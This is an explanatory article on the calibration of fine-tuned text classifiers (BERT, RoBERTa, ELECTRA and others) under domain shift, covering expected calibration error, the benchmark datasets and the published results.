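# Calibration of fine-tuned text classifiers under domain shift

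## Confidence, calibration and the test sets used to study domain shift

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a question as duplicate or new. Engineers usually build one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model. They take a neural network that has already learned the patterns of a language from a large body of unlabelled text, and train it further on labelled examples of the task. The classifier gives a probability with every label. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct.

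Labelled examples are expensive, and they often come from a different source than the text the classifier is later used on. A company may fine-tune on product reviews and run the classifier on support tickets, for example. Accuracy tends to fall after such a shift, but if the classifier's probabilities fall with it, users can still tell how far to trust the output. Research on calibration under domain shift examines whether the probabilities do fall, and by the right amount.

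### From a sentence pair to a probability

Much of this research uses natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In one SNLI example, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport". All five people who labelled the pair chose entailment.

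BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is an encoder, a model that processes a whole text at once and turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. It was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by predicting a hidden 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. A preprocessing step joins the two sentences of the football pair into one sequence, with a separator between them and a special classification marker in front. In the smaller version of BERT, the sequence then passes through 12 layers, and the output vector at the marker's position, 768 numbers long, represents the whole pair.

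Up to here everything comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning adds one new part, a classification layer with a row of weights for each label. For three labels that means 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights, next to some 110 million old ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the step as a single formula, in which $h$ is the marker's vector, $W$ the new weights and $b$ a constant for each label:

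$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The raw scores $z = Wh + b$ are the logits. They can be any size and either sign. The softmax function makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the football pair gets logits of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability, entailment, and the confidence is that probability, 0.867. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every label, and so have the same accuracy, but differ greatly in confidence.

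Multiple-choice tasks need a small variation. The network scores each candidate answer separately, one logit apiece, and the softmax runs over the candidates.

During fine-tuning, an optimiser adjusts both the old and the new weights to lower the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label (0.14 for the football pair). There is good theoretical reason to hope that this produces calibrated probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected log loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But that expectation is taken over the distribution the training data came from. A large network can also keep lowering its training loss after it classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, by raising its confidence in them. Guo and colleagues favour this explanation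 for the overconfidence they found in image classifiers.

### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The definition in Guo and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

If a classifier is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be right. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration only makes sense for a collection of predictions on texts from a particular distribution.

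This definition covers only the top label. Suppose a classifier gives each of ten sentence pairs the same probabilities, 0.7 for entailment, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, and seven turn out to be entailments and three contradictions. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives contradiction a probability of 0.1 when the actual frequency is 0.3, which would matter to anyone using it to catch contradictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) sets out two other definitions that this classifier would not meet. Class-wise calibration requires the probability of each label, taken by itself, to match that label's frequency. Multi-class calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match at once.

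The difference remains when there are only two labels. For example, a duplicate-question classifier might, at confidence 0.8, be right 90% of the time when it predicts "duplicate" and 70% of the time when it predicts "not duplicate". If the two predictions are equally common, the errors cancel and top-label calibration looks perfect. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) nevertheless finds that the top-label version is the most common in the literature, and "calibration" without a qualifier normally means this version.

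Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins. Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

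Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$. The following invented results are for 100 predictions of a three-label classifier, with bins 0.2 wide. The two lowest bins are empty. (With three labels the top probability cannot fall below one third, so the very lowest bin always is.)

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
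|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to 0.106, an ECE of 10.6 percentage points. Mean confidence is 83.6% and overall accuracy is 75%, a difference of only 8.6 points. ECE is higher because the lowest occupied bin is underconfident, with accuracy above confidence, while the other two are overconfident, and taking the absolute value stops these errors from offsetting each other. The absolute value also removes the direction of the error, so an ECE of 10.6 points could come from an overconfident classifier or an underconfident one.

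A reliability diagram shows the direction of the gap between accuracy and confidence. It plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar for each bin and a diagonal where the two are equal. The table would give points at (0.50, 0.60), above the diagonal, and at (0.72, 0.60) and (0.95, 0.85), below it. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence instead of at its centre. A point at the centre of the top bin, 0.90, would show a gap of 5 percentage points when the true gap is 10. The basic diagram omits the number of predictions in each bin, so readers can't calculate ECE from it alone. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and has other weaknesses that become serious when accuracy falls.

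### Three ways a domain can shift

Guo and colleagues factor the joint distribution of texts $X$ and labels $Y$ as $\pi(X,Y) = \pi(Y \mid X)\,\pi(X)$, where $\pi(X)$ is the distribution of texts and $\pi(Y \mid X)$ is the distribution of labels for a given text. Domain shift means that the joint distribution differs between the source domain, which supplied the fine-tuning data, and the target domain, where the classifier is used. It can differ in several ways, which affect calibration differently.

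The inputs may change while the labelling stays the same. A classifier that had learned the true probability for every possible text would remain calibrated, but real classifiers learn only from source text and have to extrapolate to other text. Calibration on the source is also an average over kinds of text, so it can fail when the mix changes. If a classifier's 0.8-confidence predictions are right 95% of the time on sports stories and 65% of the time on financial ones, it is calibrated on an even mixture of the two but overconfident by 15 percentage points on a financial newspaper.

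The label frequencies may change instead. Suppose that 37% of the pairs in the training data are paraphrases, against 19.5% in the target domain, and that paraphrases and non-paraphrases each look the same as before. If a pair's correct probability of being a paraphrase was 0.80 in the source domain, its odds were 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, those odds shrink in proportion to the prior odds, which fall from 0.587 to 0.242. The pair's odds in the target domain are therefore about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 0.62, but the classifier still outputs 0.80.

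The labelling rule may also change, so that the same text gets a different label. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. Annotators who assume that both sentences describe the same event will label the pair a contradiction, and those who don't will label it neutral. A classifier trained on the first convention and tested on the second will be confidently wrong, however well it interprets English.

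Real source and target datasets differ in three ways at once: the text comes from different sources, label frequencies differ, largely because of how candidate sentence pairs were selected, and annotators follow different instructions. A single ECE figure for the target domain cannot show how much each difference contributed to the miscalibration.

### The six datasets

Most of the discussion of encoders below is based on three pairs of source and target datasets. Desai and Durrett (2020) used these pairs in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* to test BERT and a closely related model. They fine-tuned on the source dataset and used the target dataset only for evaluation. They split each dataset's original development set in half and kept one half for testing.

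| Dataset | Role | Text | Answers to choose from | Test items in Desai and Durrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | source | photo captions | 3 labels | 4,923 |
| MNLI | target | written and spoken English | 3 labels | 4,907 |
| Quora Question Pairs | source | questions from a website | 2 labels | 20,217 |
| TwitterPPDB | target | tweets about news stories | 2 labels | 5,060 |
| SWAG | source | video and film captions | 4 endings | 10,004 |
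| HellaSWAG | target | video captions, how-to articles | 4 endings | 5,021 |

SNLI has about 570,000 pairs. Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. That keeps the labels balanced. Four more people then labelled each pair in about a tenth of the dataset, and the majority label became the official one. All five labels matched for only 58% of those pairs.

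The Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, applies SNLI's method to other text. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. One item pairs the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" and is labelled neutral. Premises average 22.3 words in MNLI and 14.1 in SNLI, and MNLI has far more language about time, belief and possibility, which is rare in SNLI's captions. The labels appear equally dependable, since individual annotators matched the official label 88.7% of the time in MNLI and 89.0% in SNLI.

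SNLI to MNLI is therefore the closest of the three to a pure change of inputs. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) assumes that the label definitions are the same because the annotators' instructions were similar. This is reasonable but probably not exactly true. SNLI's captions tie both sentences to one visible scene, which MNLI's lines from phone calls don't do, so the problem of the two boats could come up more often in MNLI. Desai and Durrett used only about half of MNLI's 20,000 development items, which may cover only five of its ten genres.

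Some studies reverse the direction and train on MNLI and test on SNLI, but their results are not interchangeable with those from SNLI to MNLI. MNLI is the broader corpus, but it does not simply contain SNLI. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, ESIM, a network that predates BERT, reached 60.7% accuracy on SNLI when trained on MNLI and 86.7% when trained on SNLI.

The paraphrase combination is messier. Quora, a question-and-answer site, released over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labeled for whether the two have the same intent. For example, "What is the most populous state in the USA?" is a duplicate of a question asking which state has the most people. According to the release text, reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, the first sample had too many duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of related questions. Quora warns that the resulting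 dataset does not represent the questions people ask on the site.

The mixture of labels therefore depends on how the pairs were collected. Non-duplicates make up 63% of the pairs according to *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark that includes the dataset, and even the official test set has a different label distribution from the training set. Duplicates are extremely rare among all possible pairs of Quora questions, and *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) reports that classifiers trained on the released pairs do not generalise to that setting. The labels are also inconsistent. In an example reprinted by the software company Explosion, two questions about the best digital marketing institute, one for Bangalore and one for Pune, are labelled "not duplicate". In a listing on the dataset site Hugging Face, two questions about why saltwater taffy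 is imported, one for Japan and one for Austria, are labelled "duplicate".

Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017) built TwitterPPDB, described in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*, by following 22 English-language news accounts, gathering tweets that linked to the same web address, and removing near-copies. For the tweet "Samsung halts production of its Galaxy Note 7 as battery problems linger", one paraphrase is another user's report that Samsung had temporarily suspended production, and one non-paraphrase is a joke about phones that won't explode if nobody builds them. A shared address only made two tweets a candidate pair in the original corpus. Six people then judged each pair, and the majority decided whether it was a paraphrase. Desai and Durrett, however, describe tweets as paraphrases if they share an address.

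Here the text, the labelling criterion and the share of positive pairs all change. The text changes from questions to headlines and jokes, and the criterion from "same intent" to "same meaning". Paraphrases make up 19.5% of the test set in Lan and colleagues, about half the share of duplicates in the Quora data. That figure is only a rough guide to Desai and Durrett's evaluation, because their splits total 56,787 pairs and the corpus paper counts 51,524. An expert who checked 300 pairs agreed with 87% of the crowd's paraphrase labels. A classifier that always matched the expert's judgement, with complete confidence, would therefore be overconfident when scored against the crowd's labels.

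SWAG and HellaSWAG test commonsense by giving the start of a scene and asking what happens next. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*'s 113,000 questions from consecutive captions of online videos and films. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano". In the right ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right answer is usually the real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong answers, and adversarial filtering selected among them. This procedure trains a classifier on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. In the rest of the data, it replaces generated endings that the classifier spots easily with others that fool it, then reshuffles the data and repeats. The classifiers used to filter SWAG were simple and picked up on style.

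SWAG still contained clues that BERT could use. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that the larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on SWAG, and still reached 74.8% when trained and tested without the opening of the scene. They built the HellaSwag dataset to remove such clues. It drops the film captions, adds articles from the how-to site WikiHow, uses a stronger language model to write the wrong endings, and uses BERT to filter them. In one item, which advises a pupil to blame technology for unfinished homework, BERT gave a probability of 29.1% to the sensible continuation and 61.5% to one about needing a traffic report while flying at high speed on a plane.

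HellaSWAG is harder than SWAG as well as a different domain, so the effects of difficulty and domain shift are easy to confuse. People answer 95.6% of its 70,000 questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. BERT gets 47.3% when fine-tuned on HellaSWAG's own training data and 34.6% when fine-tuned on SWAG. Most of the fall from its 86.7% on SWAG therefore occurs without any domain shift. The filter also favoured wrong endings that a BERT classifier had scored above easier ones, so some overconfidence in BERT and related models is nearly built into the test. A poor ECE on HellaSWAG is therefore weak evidence about calibration when ordinary text comes from a new source.

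### Confidence as a threshold

Calibration matters most in practice when confidence determines who handles a case. Guo and colleagues give the example of an automated diagnosis system that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Text systems can likewise accept labels with confidence above some threshold and send all other cases to a person.

Suppose a system accepts a classifier's labels without review when confidence is above 0.9 and sends the remaining messages to people. Out of 1,000 messages, 600 are above the threshold, with a mean confidence of 0.95. If the classifier is calibrated, about 30 of those 600 labels are wrong, and whoever set the threshold could have worked that out beforehand. Now suppose that in a new domain another 600 messages are accepted with the same mean confidence, but only 80% of the labels are right, so there are 120 errors. Because nobody reads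 the accepted messages, the extra 90 errors stay hidden until someone labels a sample from the new domain. Underconfidence sends people messages that the classifier could have handled, but this is easier to notice because their queue grows.

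## How fine-tuned encoders fare inside and outside their training domain

Most work on this subject borrows its datasets and design from Desai and Durrett, who found no earlier calibration study of large pretrained language models. They compared four classifiers. The decomposable attention model (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, with 4 million, were not pretrained as language models. Both start from ready-made vectors for single words and learn everything else from the labelled examples. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained as language models and have 110 million parameters each. RoBERTa (2019) has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer and on more text.

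Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for at most three passes through the source data. They trained every model five times from different random starts and averaged the results. They computed ECE with ten bins, using uncorrected softmax probabilities.

| Source → target | Model | ECE, source | ECE, target | Accuracy, source (%) | Accuracy, target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 84.6 | 57.1 |
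| | ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 88.3 | 60.9 |
| | BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 90.0 | 73.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 91.2 | 78.8 |
| Quora → TwitterPPDB | DA | 3.37 | 9.79 | 85.9 | 83.4 |
| | ESIM | 3.65 | 8.38 | 87.8 | 84.0 |
| | BERT | 2.71 | 8.51 | 90.3 | 87.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 9.55 | 91.1 | 86.7 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | DA | 5.98 | 40.37 | 46.8 | 32.5 |
| | ESIM | 7.01 | 19.57 | 52.1 | 32.1 |
| | BERT | 2.49 | 12.62 | 79.4 | 34.5 |
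| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 11.93 | 82.5 | 41.7 |

### Are pretrained models calibrated?

Desai and Durrett conclude that pretrained models are calibrated in-domain. This holds on these datasets, where all six in-domain ECEs for BERT and RoBERTa lie between 1.76 and 2.71 points. It's less clear that pretraining is the reason. On SNLI, which has about 549,000 training pairs, the older models, DA and ESIM, both have a lower ECE than BERT and RoBERTa. Pretraining makes a large difference only on SWAG, where DA and ESIM are right about half the time.

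Out of domain, the evidence for pretrained models is mostly that they are better calibrated than older ones. The advantage of up to 3.5 times reported in the abstract matches the most favourable out-of-domain comparison in the table, RoBERTa's ECE of 3.62 on MNLI against ESIM's 12.78. On HellaSWAG, DA is a very weak baseline, with an ECE of 40 points and an accuracy of 32%, where guessing would give 25%. RoBERTa does far better, but its ECE of 11.93 is still nearly seven times what it was on SWAG. For someone who has to set a confidence threshold, that increase matters more than the advantage over DA.

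On TwitterPPDB the advantage disappears. ESIM has the lowest ECE and RoBERTa the second highest, and all four models are within 1.5 points of each other. Pretraining raised accuracy on tweets by about three points but did not improve calibration. TwitterPPDB is also the only dataset in the table on which RoBERTa has a higher ECE than BERT.

The drop in accuracy is a poor guide to the rise in ECE. RoBERTa loses 12.4 points of accuracy between SNLI and MNLI, but its ECE rises by only 1.7. Between Quora and TwitterPPDB, it loses 4.4 points of accuracy, and its ECE rises by 7.2. A team that checked only accuracy on a small labelled sample of target text would wrongly conclude that the Twitter shift was the less harmful one. The difference may be partly because the share of paraphrases and the labelling criterion change between Quora and TwitterPPDB, whereas little besides the text changes between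 SNLI and MNLI.

RoBERTa's confidence can drop a good deal on unfamiliar text. The table gives only limits on its mean confidence, because mean confidence and accuracy never differ by more than the ECE. Mean confidence was at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG, so it fell by at least 27 points while accuracy fell by 41. From SNLI to MNLI it fell by at least 6.9 points, while accuracy fell by 12.4. On the paraphrase data the limits are too wide to tell whether it dropped or rose.

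### How far the figures can be trusted

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on the same data splits. Their out-of-domain ECEs were 4.06 on MNLI (standard deviation 0.20), 10.09 on TwitterPPDB (0.49) and 8.80 on HellaSWAG (0.65). The MNLI and TwitterPPDB figures are close to the earlier results, but the HellaSWAG figure is three points lower, which is several times the variation between runs. Both groups used the same pretrained model and about the same number of passes through the data, so other differences in training presumably explain the gap.

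Which half of the target data is used for testing can matter even more. In their appendix, Desai and Durrett give results for the halves of the development sets that they did not use for testing. On that half of HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE is 2.24, compared with 12.62 on the test half, and RoBERTa's is 5.71, compared with 11.93. RoBERTa's accuracy is 59.0% on one half and 41.7% on the other. With about 5,000 questions in each half, chance would produce a difference of only about a point, so the halves are very unlikely to be random samples of the same questions. Cutting an unshuffled file of captions and how-to articles in the middle might explain the difference, but this is a guess.

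ECE varies less between halves on the other two targets. RoBERTa has an ECE of 1.41 on the spare half of MNLI and 3.62 on the test half, with nearly the same accuracy. On TwitterPPDB, BERT has an ECE of 11.30 on the spare half and 8.51 on the test half, which makes it worse than RoBERTa on the spare half but better on the test half. Out-of-domain differences of two or three points between models should therefore carry little weight, and the HellaSWAG figures should carry less than the others.

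### Small and large versions of BERT

The usual expectation that larger models are worse calibrated came from image classifiers. Guo and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and varied the networks' depth and width. Deeper and wider networks made fewer errors but had higher ECE. This was an in-domain result, because the test and training pictures came from the same collection.

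Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, ran the corresponding experiment on text. They tested five versions of BERT, ranging from one with 2 layers and 4 million parameters to BERT-base, with 12 layers and 110 million. Apart from size, the five are alike in architecture and pretraining data. They also tested ALBERT, which has BERT-base's depth and width but only 12 million parameters, largely because its layers share their weights. Each figure below is an average over five random starts, again with ten bins and no correction. The columns marked "same" give the ECE when the fine-tuning and test data come from the same dataset.

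| Model (layers × width) | SNLI, same | MNLI, same | SNLI → MNLI | Accuracy, SNLI → MNLI (%) | TwitterPPDB, same | Quora → TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (2 × 128) | 2.61 | 3.61 | 19.64 | 47.73 | 6.27 | 8.89 |
| Mini (4 × 256) | 3.64 | 4.75 | 15.61 | 56.57 | 5.06 | 10.03 |
| Small (4 × 512) | 3.63 | 4.28 | 14.55 | 57.61 | 5.74 | 9.01 |
| Medium (8 × 512) | 4.46 | 4.79 | 15.43 | 63.13 | 6.66 | 8.84 |
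| ALBERT (12 × 768) | 0.86 | 3.29 | 8.36 | 67.09 | 3.17 | 8.05 |
| BERT-base (12 × 768) | 2.70 | 4.72 | 7.25 | 69.88 | 5.73 | 7.59 |

In-domain, the small models are calibrated about as well as the larger ones. In Dan and Roth's tests, the tiny model has a lower ECE than BERT-base on four of six datasets. On one dataset, of positive and negative film reviews, ECE rises steadily across the five BERTs, from 4.49 for the smallest to 8.07 for the largest, while accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in images. ECE doesn't rise steadily with model size on the other datasets. On SNLI, for instance, the medium model has the highest ECE, and the smallest and largest BERTs are about equal.

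The tiny model and BERT-base looked equally well calibrated on held-out SNLI pairs, but when the SNLI-trained models are tested on MNLI, the tiny model's ECE is 19.64 and BERT-base's is 7.25. Anyone who chose the tiny model based on its SNLI calibration would have had no warning of this gap. The three models between them in size all have an ECE of around 15 on MNLI, so most of the improvement comes with the last step up to BERT-base.

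Dan and Roth conclude that larger models tend to be better calibrated out-of-domain. The evidence is strong on inference but weak on paraphrases. On TwitterPPDB, ECE ranges only from 7.59 to 10.03, and the tiny model does slightly better than two larger ones. Given how much ECE differed between the two halves of this dataset in the earlier study, BERT-base's small lead may be the only real difference between the models here.

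Even on inference, model size is confounded with accuracy. The tiny model is right on fewer than half of the MNLI pairs, and BERT-base on 70%. The tiny model's mean confidence there was at most 67.4%, by the same arithmetic as before, and BERT-base's may have been as high as 77.1%. So the tiny model may have been no more confident than BERT-base, just wrong far more often at a similar level of confidence.

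ALBERT has about a ninth as many stored parameters as BERT-base, but it is nearly as accurate, and its ECE when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI is only a point higher. This suggests that the number of stored parameters does not determine calibration. Depth and width, or simply the accuracy that comes with them, fit the results better.

The table also compares calibration on the same target text with and without a domain shift, which Desai and Durrett's does not. BERT-base has an ECE of 5.73 on TwitterPPDB when fine-tuned on TwitterPPDB and 7.59 when fine-tuned on Quora. About three quarters of the miscalibration on tweets is therefore present without any domain shift. Someone making the more usual comparison, between ECE on Quora and ECE on tweets, would attribute the entire increase to the shift.

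TwitterPPDB has about 47,000 training pairs and Quora about 364,000, which complicates the comparison because a smaller training set may itself hurt calibration. Noisy labels may also matter. The comparison still shows differences between the models. ALBERT's calibration error on the tweets rises from 3.17 to 8.05, so most of its problem comes from the shift. On MNLI, BERT-base's error rises from 4.72 to 7.25 and the tiny model's from 3.61 to 19.64. The tiny model can be reasonably well calibrated on MNLI text, provided its training data included such text.

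The older finding about images holds less strongly for newer models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports that calibration declined less with model size and with distribution shift in more recent image classifiers than in earlier ones, and attributes much of the difference to architecture. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that in current image models ECE can fall as the shift gets worse, although accuracy falls too. That makes sense if a model starts out underconfident, because a shift that lowers accuracy more than confidence then brings the two closer together.

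### Which encoder?

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, widened the comparison to five encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Pretraining is one of the main differences between them. For example, XLNet learned to predict words in shuffled order, and ELECTRA learned to spot words that another network had swapped in. Their base versions have 109 to 140 million parameters, and their large versions have 335 to 350 million. Xiao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every combination of encoder and dataset, and repeated each experiment with six random seeds.

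Xiao and colleagues used SWAG and HellaSWAG for commonsense reasoning. For sentiment, they trained on IMDb film reviews and tested on Yelp restaurant reviews. For inference, they trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the reverse of the two earlier studies, so their inference results are not directly comparable with the 3.62 or 7.25 above. They say that their inference and sentiment classifiers still predict well out-of-domain.

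All five encoders were worse calibrated out-of-domain than in-domain, and their ranking was similar across tasks. BERT was the worst calibrated in-domain, while ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in every setting. XLNet's calibration worsened the most when the domain changed.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a larger pretraining corpus may improve calibration, since BERT was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text and the other four encoders on at least 85. Corpus size can't explain the out-of-domain differences, because XLNet had as much pretraining text as ELECTRA. They also suggest that the pretraining tasks are responsible. This is possible, but the encoders differ in several ways, and isolating the effect of one difference would require pretraining new encoders from scratch, which Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to do.

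ELECTRA was also the most accurate of the five, and low out-of-domain ECE generally went with low error, so its better calibration may partly reflect its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also measured refinement, which is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. They calculated the share of all pairs of predictions in which a wrong prediction had higher confidence than a right one, and ELECTRA did best on this measure too. But an accurate classifier has fewer wrong predictions to form such pairs, so the measure doesn't show whether ELECTRA's advantage goes beyond accuracy.

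Xiao and colleagues agree with Dan and Roth about model size, and they base their conclusion on more encoders. Out-of-domain, the large versions had lower ECE than the base versions. In-domain, their ECE was slightly higher on sentiment and inference and clearly lower on commonsense. Xiao and colleagues recommend the larger version to anyone who can run it. That seems fair for the encoders they tested, if only because the larger versions also made fewer errors.

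### Encoders since 2022

These results all concern encoders from 2018 to 2020 and are best read as historical. Few researchers seem to have measured the calibration of newer encoders, such as DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, under domain shift. None of the recent studies below fine-tunes ModernBERT on one dataset and measures its ECE on another, the way Desai and Durrett did with BERT.

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) compares the in-domain calibration of ModernBERT and BERT on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records to which a classifier must assign any number of codes. ModernBERT's ECE is 2.6 and BERT's is 3.2, but rare codes presumably dominate that average. On the most frequent codes, the figures are 18.8 and 18.9. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) covers DeBERTa-v3-large on several datasets. The model's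 ECE is 1.3 points where accuracy is 98% and 14.1 where accuracy is 71%. The study varies how often each class occurs but not where the texts come from, so these measurements are also in-domain.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) provides the most useful recent results for a real change of dataset. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to label social-media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Using ten datasets in five languages, they tested the encoders both on the dataset that supplied the training texts and on the others. Their results average over many combinations of source and target, while the earlier studies used two or three hand-picked ones. One of the encoders, XLM-EMO, builds on the older XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa.

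| Encoder | ECE, same dataset | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| tabularisai | 12.9 | 22.6 |
| XLM-EMO | 13.4 | 19.5 |

The out-of-domain increase is expected by now, but the in-domain ECE is surprisingly high, at roughly five times what Desai and Durrett found for BERT and RoBERTa. Piccolo and colleagues describe these encoders as much too confident. The training loss weighted emotions differently, but removing the effect of those weights did not change calibration. A shortage of training data is a more likely reason. Several of the emotion datasets have only 1,300 to 1,450 training texts and the largest has about 25,000, whereas SNLI has more than half a million pairs.

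Small test sets may also account for part of the ECE. One has 163 texts, and when those are spread over 15 bins, accuracy will differ from confidence in most bins by chance alone. This is unlikely to explain all 13 points, since it should affect the larger test sets much less. Pretrained encoders are apparently well calibrated in-domain when they are fine-tuned on plenty of labelled data, and the three source datasets in the 2020 study are all very large.

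The newer studies disagree on how model size affects calibration. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) finds an ECE of 2.7 to 3.3 for specialised BERT models with six or more layers and 16.5 for one with four, so a small model can be less well calibrated than larger ones even on the kind of text it was built for. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) compares several kinds of text classifier with up to 12 layers and finds that calibration stays flat or gets worse as the models grow.

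Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, tested six encoders based on ModernBERT's design, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each encoder reads a question together with its possible answers and, having been trained on many tasks rather than one, can take on new ones. On a benchmark of 209 tasks, 145 of which were not in the training data, ECE rises from 6.9 for the smallest encoder to 19.1 for the largest, with one small dip in between. Dan and Roth, as well as Xiao and colleagues, found the opposite trend out-of-domain.

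The results do not strictly conflict, because an unfamiliar task is different from an unfamiliar domain. The smallest encoder's low ECE is also less impressive than it looks. The encoder answers 43% of the questions correctly, while giving every option the same probability gets 33% with an ECE of only 3.8. On four text-classification datasets that were new to all six encoders, ECE shows no trend with size. On another 37 benchmarks, ECE rises from 7.6 for the smallest encoder to 15.8 for the largest, but the largest is better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

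## What expected calibration error reports when accuracy falls

Most comparisons in the previous section were between models or datasets that differed in accuracy as well as in ECE. An inequality links ECE to accuracy and mean confidence. The limits on RoBERTa's confidence given above come from this inequality, which also shows how much of a rise in ECE can be due to lost accuracy alone.

### ECE, mean confidence and accuracy

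Let $w_m = |B_m|/n$ be the share of predictions in bin $m$. Mean confidence over the whole test set is the weighted average of the bins' mean confidences, and accuracy is the weighted average of their accuracies. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} = \sum_{m} w_m \bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

ECE adds up the same terms but drops their minus signs. Since positive and negative terms can only bring a sum closer to zero,

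$$\text{ECE} \ge \bigl|\,\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc}\,\bigr|$$

ECE equals the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction. More generally, let $O$ be the total contribution of the overconfident bins to ECE and $U$ that of the underconfident ones. ECE is $O + U$, while mean confidence minus accuracy is $O - U$. In the invented example of 100 predictions, $O$ was 9.6 points and $U$ was 1.0, so ECE was 10.6 and the difference was 8.6. *V-ECE* (2026) makes the same split for two-label classifiers and estimates each part separately, so users can see the direction of the error. Lane points out that comparing mean confidence with accuracy amounts to computing ECE with a single bin.

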